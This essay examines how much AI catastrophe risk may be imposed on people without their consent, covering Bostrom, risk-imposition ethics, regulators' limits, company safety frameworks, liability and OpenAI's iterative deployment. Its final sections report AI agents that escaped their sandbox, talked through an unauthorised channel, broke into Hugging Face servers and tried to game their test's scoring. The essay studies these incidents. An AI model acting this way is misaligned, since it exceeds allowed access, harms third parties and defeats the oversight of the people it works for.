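Someone else built a more disturbing case from a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. The first calculation would then justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the calculation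 shows only what would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected losses are equal. This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that the 97 percent figure alone cannot justify a launch.

Several readers also objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome. A small group might use superintelligence to rule everyone else forever or keep them in servitude. If people considered such a life worse than death, the formula would need a negative value for that outcome, and the acceptable risk would be lower.

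### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom acknowledges that the case for hurrying is weaker if medicine could extend life without superintelligence. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

One commenter argued that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* should have estimated how likely better medicine is. The paper works through many rates of safety progress in detail, but it treats better medicine as a separate possibility and gives it no probability. This matters because a 30-year-old doesn't need a treatment for ageing this decade. She may not need one until she is old, and each advance could keep her alive until the next.

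Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but he said it had been slow so far. AI systems short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to put off any pause until late in development. Others raised cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He thinks there is a fair chance that current methods preserve enough of the brain, but hardly anyone uses them. Neither side offered an estimate, so the argument over medicine remains open. The first calculation assumes that never launching means living another 40 years, but medical progress could lengthen those lives.

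### Bostrom's answer to his critics

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct overall. He sees it as one of several views that a sensible person might give some weight to, and he wanted to know what followed from it. He pointed out that his earlier papers had explored the opposite view in the same way, and that governments follow that view even less. The paper says that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

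Häggström regards this as an escape route, because Bostrom can answer critics who call the paper's recommendations reckless by saying that they are only the results of a calculation. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when the other half may never appear. Kulveit had a related worry on the forum. He expected people to quote the surgery analogy and the advice to move quickly as general support for faster development.

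The paper's wording makes it easy to quote Bostrom's conclusion without the person-affecting view it depends on, although philosophers often work out the implications of a view they don't hold, and his title does refer to "existing people". The abstract opens with the unconditional claim that developing superintelligence resembles surgery and not roulette, and it mentions the person-affecting view only in the next sentence. In the working paper, Bostrom also writes that it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, whereas in the forum version this only "becomes plausible".

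### Aaronson's 2 percent

In a March 2023 blog post, written while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson defined the "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2 percent, a figure he did not derive from a model.

Aaronson's number is close to the limit for Jones's most cautious planner, but the two are hard to compare because Jones's planner accepts risk for extra consumption, while Aaronson would accept it for knowledge. His number is a judgment about how much he values that knowledge, so nobody can check it by correcting a formula.

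In Bostrom's first calculation, which counts only the remaining years of people now alive, a 2 percent risk of extinction breaks even if AI extends their average from 40 years to 40.8, a gain of about ten months. Anyone who expects AI to cure ageing but still sets the limit at 2 percent must therefore be counting something that Bostrom left out, such as future generations or a strong reluctance to gamble with everyone's life at once.

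## Risks imposed on people who have not agreed to them

Scott Aaronson can decide how much risk to accept for himself, but the 2 percent risk he named would fall on everyone alive, and hardly any of them have had a say in it. Even a gamble with good odds raises the question of who may take it on other people's behalf. Philosophers call this the problem of risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

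### Why a simple right does not work

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that he believed people have rights, such as the right not to be killed, which nobody may violate for the sake of a greater total good. He then asked how large a risk of violating such a right must be before imposing it counts as a violation. If any risk counts, nobody may drive, because every car journey exposes some pedestrian to a small risk of death.

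The opposite answer is that only actual harm violates a right. Suppose a man aims a gun with a million chambers and one bullet at a sleeping stranger. A rich friend has promised to pay for a hundred life-saving operations if he pulls the trigger. The expected benefit far outweighs the expected harm, and the stranger will almost certainly be unhurt. Most people would still say the man should not pull the trigger. But if only actual harm violates a right, he may do it, and he may impose any other risk with good enough odds.

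A fixed limit on probability doesn't solve the problem either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of scratching someone's car is trivial, but the same chance of killing them is serious, so the limit would have to vary with the harm. Many people could also each impose a risk just below the limit on the same person, whose total risk would then exceed it.

Nozick considered allowing risky acts as long as the risk-taker compensates anyone who is harmed. He saw that this would leave people afraid. Someone who knows that strangers may break her arm if they pay her afterwards will still worry that it will happen. Compensation is also impossible for a person who has died.

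### Hansson's fair practice

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but he allows exceptions. He accepts an exposure only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage, so a large benefit to other people is not enough to justify it.

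Hansson reaches this condition through examples of exchange. Two drivers each endanger the other, and each gains the freedom to drive. The risks exchanged need not be the same. One person may live near a factory that makes medicines while another lives near a power station, and both may be better off than if neither plant existed. A cyclist who never drives still benefits from ambulances and deliveries. The sleeping stranger gains nothing in return for the risk from the gun, so the condition forbids the shot, however small the chance of harm.

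The test's main weakness is that its result depends on how much one counts as part of the system. A factory that poisons a poor district for other people's profit fails if the system is the factory alone. Its owner can reply that the factory is part of industrial society, which has made even the poor district richer, but almost any risk would pass on those terms. A stricter version would allow a risk only if the system needs it to deliver its benefits and the people who bear it get a fair share of those benefits.

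AI passes the lenient test more easily than the strict one. If advanced AI cures diseases and the cures reach everyone, even a farmer who has never used a computer may benefit. But she and the developer do not impose similar risks on each other, as two drivers do. A few companies expose eight billion people to risk, and nobody has guaranteed her a share of the cures.

### Prospects beforehand or losses afterwards

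Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether an act could be justified to each person it affects. They compare one person's complaint with another's and do not let small gains to many people add up to outweigh a terrible loss to one. They disagree about whether a person's complaint against a risky act depends on her prospects beforehand or on what happens to her.

Johann Frick defends the first answer in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each of them with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full health and a one-in-1,000 chance of death. Frick would choose the second, because a parent who cared only about her own child would accept that risk of death to avoid the certainty of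 a permanent limp. The government can therefore justify the choice to every family in advance.

About a thousand children will then die, and death is a far greater loss than a limp. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve (2013) argue that people should decide as they would with full information. Someone who compares complaints one by one would choose the first vaccine if she had a list of the thousand names. She knows that such a list will exist one day, so it seems odd for her to choose differently because she hasn't seen it yet.

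Judging by losses has its own problem, since it seems to require grounding every aircraft. If airlines fly for long enough, an aircraft will fall on somebody in her garden, and her death is much worse for her than a slower journey is for any passenger.

Frick's view also seems to permit a state to pick a few citizens by lottery and force them into deadly medical experiments, because if the experiments produce enough cures, everyone's prospects may be better with the lottery than without it. Frick replies that the state must be able to justify each stage of a policy to each person at that stage. Once the lottery has picked a man, nobody can tell him that the experiment improves his prospects. The vaccine has no such stage, because when the doctors give the injections, nobody knows who is unprotected.

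John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), adds that a risk can wrong someone even if nothing happens to her, because it takes away safe options. If someone buries a mine in a field, a walker who happens to miss it still had fewer safe paths than she thought. This helps explain the sleeping stranger's complaint, although a very small risk presumably takes away very little.

Extinction differs from the vaccine example because the technology kills either everyone or no one. If it kills everyone, each person has the strongest possible complaint, but patients whom it would have cured have the same complaint if developers hold it back. Comparing people's losses therefore does not settle whether to release it. Comparing their prospects does not settle it either because, as Bostrom found, a release that improves an old or sick person's prospects may worsen a healthy young person's.

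On Frick's reply about stages, an AI developer might justify starting a project by pointing to everyone's prospects at the time. But if tests later show that the system is more dangerous than anyone expected, the developer has to make a new case for release based on that evidence.

### From the taxi to the ballot box

Häggström's 2025 paper on AI begins with a passenger riding in a taxi with her two closest relatives when a bridge starts to lift ahead of them. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. She refuses. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5.

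Häggström names three differences between the cases. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody can reliably estimate them for a new AI model. Far more is at stake with AI. And the driver asked permission, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering. He thinks all three oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver.

The second difference can also favour Altman, because GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes. The taxi bet is so bad that permission hardly matters. A passenger with 40 years left to live would give up 146 days of life on average to save five minutes. The example works better if the bet is a good one. If the passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, jumping might be sensible, but the driver should still ask the people in the car if he can.

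Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Häggström considers extending this rule to technologies that affect everybody, and mentions geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as perhaps the closest parallel to AI. He concludes that the extension fails, for a reason that Hansson gave in 2006. Informed consent includes the right to refuse, so each person could veto a project that affects everyone. If 99.99 percent of the world's population agreed to the project, the remaining 800,000 people could still stop it. Häggström accepts that technological progress would then stop. But Hansson thinks it is wrong to call an arrangement informed consent if people can't opt out of it.

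A universal veto would also be hard to apply consistently. A patient who needs a cure could try to veto a ban on the technology that might provide it. A developer who holds back arguably just fails to help her and doesn't impose a risk on her, but that defense is weaker for a government that forbids others to help her.

Häggström therefore asks for democratic, collective consent. He points out that even a successful transition to advanced AI would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, so people have a claim to be consulted whether or not they fear extinction. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and says neither condition is met today.

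Collective consent is easier to obtain than unanimous consent, but it gives a weaker justification. A majority can vote to endanger a minority. American voters could authorise American companies to take a risk, but they could hardly consent on behalf of people in Kenya or Bangladesh. Children cannot vote, although they have the most to lose, and many adults live under governments they cannot remove. A vote also cannot make a reckless risk reasonable, but it does give people a chance to stop a project before the harm occurs, which they would not get from the companies' good intentions or a later court case.

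### What a safety regulator tolerates

People rarely vote on particular dangers and usually rely on regulators to set limits for those exposed. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and a risk below a lower limit as broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would take money or effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

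The upper limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. For members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, it is 1 in 10,000. Workers at least receive wages and can look for another job, so the stricter limit for the public gives some weight to consent. The lower limit is one in a million for both groups. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the same two figures for the public near British nuclear plants, per year of plant operation.

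The HSE designed these limits for people near a particular hazard. Applied to all eight billion people, they would allow a great many deaths.

| Yearly chance of death for each person | The HSE's judgment | Expected deaths a year among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | 8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | 8,000 |

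The last row matches Häggström's figure for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, though his is for one release and the HSE's is for a year. A British regulator would hardly worry about the risk to each person, but the two cases differ in how many people face it. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it in a year, the plant would kill about one person a century on average.

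For this reason the HSE also limits large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. For exactly 50 deaths, that is an average of one death a century. The same average would limit the chance of an accident that kills eight billion people to about 1 in 800 billion a year. No safety argument about a new technology is reliable enough to show that a risk is that low, so such a limit would amount to a ban.

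The dispute about AI doesn't depend on which of these methods is used. Aaronson's 2 percent is 200 times the yearly upper limit for the public. Even if it were spread equally over the rest of the century, it would be about 1 in 3,700 a year, nearly three times the limit. Supporters of AI can argue that its benefits are great enough to justify an exception to the limit.

### What AI developers say they will accept

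Ziosi and colleagues note that in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft accidents. AI developers, unlike airlines, mostly set their own limits, in documents they call safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

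None of the twelve states how much risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity, though some define the severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would tolerate, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would release a system with a 1 percent chance of killing thousands. Google DeepMind says it sets no acceptance criteria for the risk that a system pursues the wrong goals, and calls its thresholds in that area exploratory.

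Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies seek outside guidance or public input when deciding how much risk to accept. Nearly all scored zero. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for referring to research and industry forums. The lack of outside input matters more for consent than the missing numbers do, because a company could publish an exact limit without having consulted anyone else.

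The scores measure only what companies have written, not what they do, and most of the reviewers work for SaferAI, which helped G42, another of the twelve companies, write its framework. But the findings agree with later work. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still described developers' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability, and said that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently.

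A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards or stop. Companies have a fair reason to prefer this kind of threshold, since they can test what a system can do but have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. An invented figure could give a false sense of precision. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) say in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

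Ziosi and colleagues point out that the same ability is more dangerous when more criminals want to use it or when defences are weak, so the risk can grow while a system stays below such a threshold. Many frameworks lack the safety margin called for in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and they rarely add up the different risks of one system. Some companies also consider only marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. People asked to accept these risks could not learn from the frameworks how likely they are to be harmed.

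### Why liability cannot deter the worst harm

Liability law is another substitute for consent. It gives companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they do, without requiring them to get everyone's permission first. Courts can also require more precautions than an industry usually takes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the judges compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found the owner at fault. By the same reasoning, an AI company might be negligent if it ignored a sensible safety standard, even if its competitors ignored it too.

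Deterrence weakens once the harm exceeds what the firm owns. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion builds a system with a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. A $2 billion precaution that removes the danger would be well worth it for society, but the firm's owners would lose money by buying it. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof".

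Nuclear power has had this problem since the 1950s. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap does not limit the damage. Japan made liability unlimited, but this did not prevent the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and the operator needed enormous state help to pay the claims. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear governance before the accident, in which formal compliance hid uncomfortable knowledge.

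The risk of human extinction adds nothing to a company's expected legal costs, however likely extinction is, because there would be no victim left to sue, no court to hear the claim and no company to pay. Executives have a personal reason to be careful, since they would die too, but that reason accounts only for their own lives and not for those of the other eight billion people.

Gabriel Weil, an American legal scholar, proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If a system escaped its developer's control and did $1 million of damage, the developer would also pay for the much larger disaster it had risked. This would deter companies before they cause a catastrophe too large for them to pay for, but it works only if small accidents come first and courts can estimate how much worse they could have been.

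Kierans and colleagues would instead have a federal body certify companies that document their safety work, with a cap on liability as the incentive. A cap further weakens deterrence for the largest harms, so preventing them would depend mostly on the certifier finding problems before an accident. The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

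### What the public says it would accept

Surveys can show whether a company is right to assume that people would agree to a risk, although they are no substitute for consent. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians who were asked about particular risks and what people might get in return. The survey's technical report is dated November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

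Half the respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Häggström expected most people to find a 1 percent risk absurd even for a thousand-year life. The survey only partly supports him, because only half refused the risk, and the benefit they refused was much smaller than a thousand-year life.

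The survey also found that 94 percent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, and a 1 percent risk is 300,000 times as large. Many people who expected AI to be as safe as flying must therefore have accepted a far greater risk in another answer. They may have been thinking of ordinary AI products when they compared AI to aviation, or changed their minds when asked to consider large benefits. Either way, no single figure from the survey represents the risk that Australians accept.

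In his title, Noetel compares the experts' estimates of AI risk to five large airliners crashing every day. The comparison can mislead because it is an average over many possible futures. In most of them no catastrophe happens, and in a few it happens all at once, so the public would not get the daily warnings that plane crashes would provide.

American survey results are less specific about how much risk people would accept. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never be built. Few people would argue for an unsafe system, and support for waiting until AI is "proven safe" does not show how much remaining risk they would accept.

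Other surveys measure how dangerous people think AI is rather than how much danger they would accept. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64 percent of Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, up from 52 percent in 2024. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, based on a survey about AI and national security, comes closer to measuring acceptance. It reports that 61 percent of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above a threshold they would set themselves.

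None of this has yet produced the elections that Häggström wants. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter can fear extinction and still choose a candidate because of rent or medical bills due this month. But a government elected on those issues has no clear mandate from its voters on AI, and people outside the United States had no vote.

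## The claim that releasing AI systems makes them safer

Voters have not decided how much risk AI developers may impose on other people, so the developers decide for themselves when a system is safe enough to release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defends its releases partly on safety grounds. It argues that a company can learn things by releasing a series of systems and studying what goes wrong that it could not have learned in the laboratory. If so, speed and safety conflict much less than critics believe. This argument for iterative deployment resembles Wildavsky's case for trial and error and depends on similar conditions.

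### OpenAI's argument in steps

OpenAI has developed the argument over several years. *Language model safety and misuse* reviews two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and other models, and reports that misuse often took different forms from the ones OpenAI had feared most. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It describes releasing each system to a gradually widening group, largely through OpenAI's own services, where the company could watch for misuse and act on it. It also says that society must have time to adjust.

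OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, added a claim about the pace of progress. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, to arrive in one sudden step. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Put together, the argument has four premises:

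1. AI progress is continuous, so each system is only somewhat more capable than the last.
2. Real use reveals failures that laboratory tests miss.
3. What developers learn from one system carries over to the next.
4. Society needs time, and experience of weaker systems, to adapt to stronger ones.

OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

That conclusion also requires the failures to be recoverable, since developers can't learn from a failure that leaves them no chance to try again. OpenAI partly acknowledges this. It lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible results of AI, and says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had helped develop. In 2023 it also promised more caution as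 its models became more capable. OpenAI therefore does not claim that every release is safe, and its critics mostly accept that developers can learn something from use, but the two sides disagree about how long the premises will remain true.

The second premise also supports less than it seems to, because a company can learn from real use without offering a system to the public, for example by letting a few employees work with it under supervision. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone has dealt with them, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. To justify a public release on safety grounds, OpenAI would have to show that it would learn something it could not learn from a smaller trial. This is sometimes true, because millions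 of users try things that a hundred employees would not think of.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the complete model that November, and widespread misuse did not follow.

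In its 2025 text, OpenAI presents this episode as a product of its old view of progress. On that view, AGI would arrive suddenly, so developers could prepare only by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, had worked on the release and rejected this account. Nolan quotes him as saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of this had assumed a sudden jump to AGI.

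Brundage cared about the history because it would set a standard for later releases. He thought the text treated concerns as alarmist and implied that a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it acts on them. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar demand the night before Challenger's launch.

OpenAI does not state such a rule in its text, and it says elsewhere that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. Brundage was also defending his own work, but the staged release supports his account of what happened, and OpenAI seems to have moved slightly towards it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage as saying that the company "didn't release the model", while the version on OpenAI's site reads "initially didn't release the model".

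GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that does not show that withholding it was a mistake. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), other people can copy them and the company cannot get them back. OpenAI released smaller versions first, which delayed wider use by a few months but let it look for misuse while it could still withhold the full model. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the purpose of iterative deployment is to test whether a model is dangerous while the developer can still switch it off.

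### Whether progress is continuous

Mowshowitz agreed with iterative deployment for the systems of 2025, provided that developers took proper precautions. His biggest disagreement with OpenAI was over whether advanced AI can remain a tool under human control, but he also rejected the premise that AI progress is continuous. He expects phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the danger. He suggests GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, as possible past examples. These are weak evidence, because he says only that they felt like jumps, and developers coped with them. He is more worried about a future system whose greater ability defeats the existing safeguards and makes their failure more harmful.

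Such a change is possible even if a system's abilities improve smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack requires 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete about 1 percent of its attacks. At 95 percent per step it will complete 36 percent, and at 99 percent it will complete 82 percent. The success rate on single steps would improve steadily, but the share of attacks completed would jump from almost none to most. Experience with the 80 percent system would therefore do little to prepare people for the 99 percent one.

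Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always meet those conditions. More frequent releases would make each change smaller but leave less time to study each release.

A developer who follows this method also needs to know when to stop, and Mowshowitz thinks the method is worth using only if it helps them do so. He argues that when AI abilities grow exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm will always respond too late. OpenAI refers hard decisions to its Preparedness Framework, which does not specify an acceptable probability of harm.

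Release can also work against the fourth premise. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a great increase in AI spending and brought OpenAI much more capital. The public gained experience with a fairly weak system, but competitors and investors hurried to build stronger ones. If a release gives people a year of practice but brings the next system forward by two years, society has less time to adapt than it would have had without the release. Nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, so the size of this effect is a guess.

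### The doomed rock climber

OpenAI argues that small failures help developers prevent large ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that preventing the small failures may lead to a worse one later. They imagine someone watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks the onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The onlooker should refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and a fall that might have broken a few bones could then kill her.

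Applied to AI, the argument's premises are that a serious failure will happen at some point, that it will do more harm if the system is more powerful by then, and that safety measures postpone the first failure while systems keep gaining power. If all three are true, safety work makes the expected disaster worse. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

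The certainty of failure is an obvious assumption to question, because safety measures might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they will, since safety measures depend on fallible people and physical devices, which limits their reliability. Harm also requires less precision than safety, because almost any random use of great power does damage. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a temporary lapse in safety would eventually allow a disaster.

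A made-up example shows how much the total risk depends on how much developers learn from each release. Suppose the first release carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and each new system would be twice as dangerous as the one before if developers learned nothing. The total risk over ten releases is about 9 percent if the lessons from each release remove 60 percent of the next system's danger, but about 42 percent if they remove only 40 percent. Developers learn from every release in both cases, so the fact that they are learning does not show that each system is safer than the last.

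The argument about the climber judges safety measures by the size of the first failure, a weakness that Cappelen and colleagues partly concede. In one of their examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000, so nobody should abandon the village to keep the first attack small. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI is different because nobody can be certain that the later disasters will happen whatever people do, and an early accident might make them less likely.

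A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on the climber paper, pointed out that many of the people most worried about AI ask developers to halt. This is like persuading the climber to come down, and the paper's argument does not count against it. The argument applies better to safety work that makes a product reliable enough to sell, which helps pay for a more powerful successor.

Cappelen and Hawthorne developed the idea in a second paper, *AI Survival Stories*, written with Simon Goldstein. They argue that accidents can serve as warnings, so people who want a ban on dangerous AI research should be ready to use an accident to win support for it. In a reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred raise moral and practical objections. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely to get a ban that might never come and might not be necessary.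 People may also disagree about what an accident shows, and companies that profit from AI may describe it as a technical fault they can fix. To be a useful warning, an accident would have to be alarming enough to make people act but not cause irreparable damage. There might also be no warning if a dangerous system behaved well until it was too powerful to stop.

In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they want to make political use of accidents that happen anyway, and do not support causing or allowing them. This answers much of the moral objection, but not the practical objections. Those also count against iterative deployment, because developers also need their early failures to be visible, unambiguous and small.

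### What OpenAI learned from limited use

OpenAI offered new evidence for its method on 20 July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. It had let some employees use an unreleased model that could work on a problem for very long periods without help. The model behaved in ways the company's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on an internal messaging service, but the task's instructions said to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the barrier that kept it offline, then posted the results on the website. Earlier models had given up at that barrier. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that blocked it.

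OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to follow its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

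This is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss. It is much weaker evidence for releasing systems to the public, because the lessons came from a small internal trial that the company could stop at any time. Mowshowitz had already distinguished this kind of closed deployment from open deployment, and thought a developer could responsibly be far bolder with closed deployment because the developer has better options if something goes wrong.

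Even this trial was not fully contained. The model posted results related to a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. This did no harm, and the contestants presumably welcomed the idea, but OpenAI could not have taken the information back if it had been dangerous.

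The case also counts against a strong version of continuity. The new model was more persistent than its predecessors, and that was enough to get it past a barrier that had stopped them. OpenAI itself says that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss such behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published this account, it also linked its own systems to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July and explained the incident more fully a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

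OpenAI had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, to decide what safeguards they would need. It ran the tests with some of its usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Many copies of the models were working as agents on separate tasks. They exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, got around the isolation to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass the test. The model responsible for most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

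According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 10 and 13 July. They obtained passwords, keys and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public collection. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected, although agents later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

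OpenAI let METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents had found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI adds that its scoring system did not make the check they were trying to satisfy, so the attack did not improve their scores.

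OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates below come from its own reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the cyber tests; they advise that the run need not stop |
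| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents disables an internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cyber tests |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |

The break-in happened about six weeks after the first sighting of forbidden internet access. OpenAI says the managers who responded to the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company discovered its role only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

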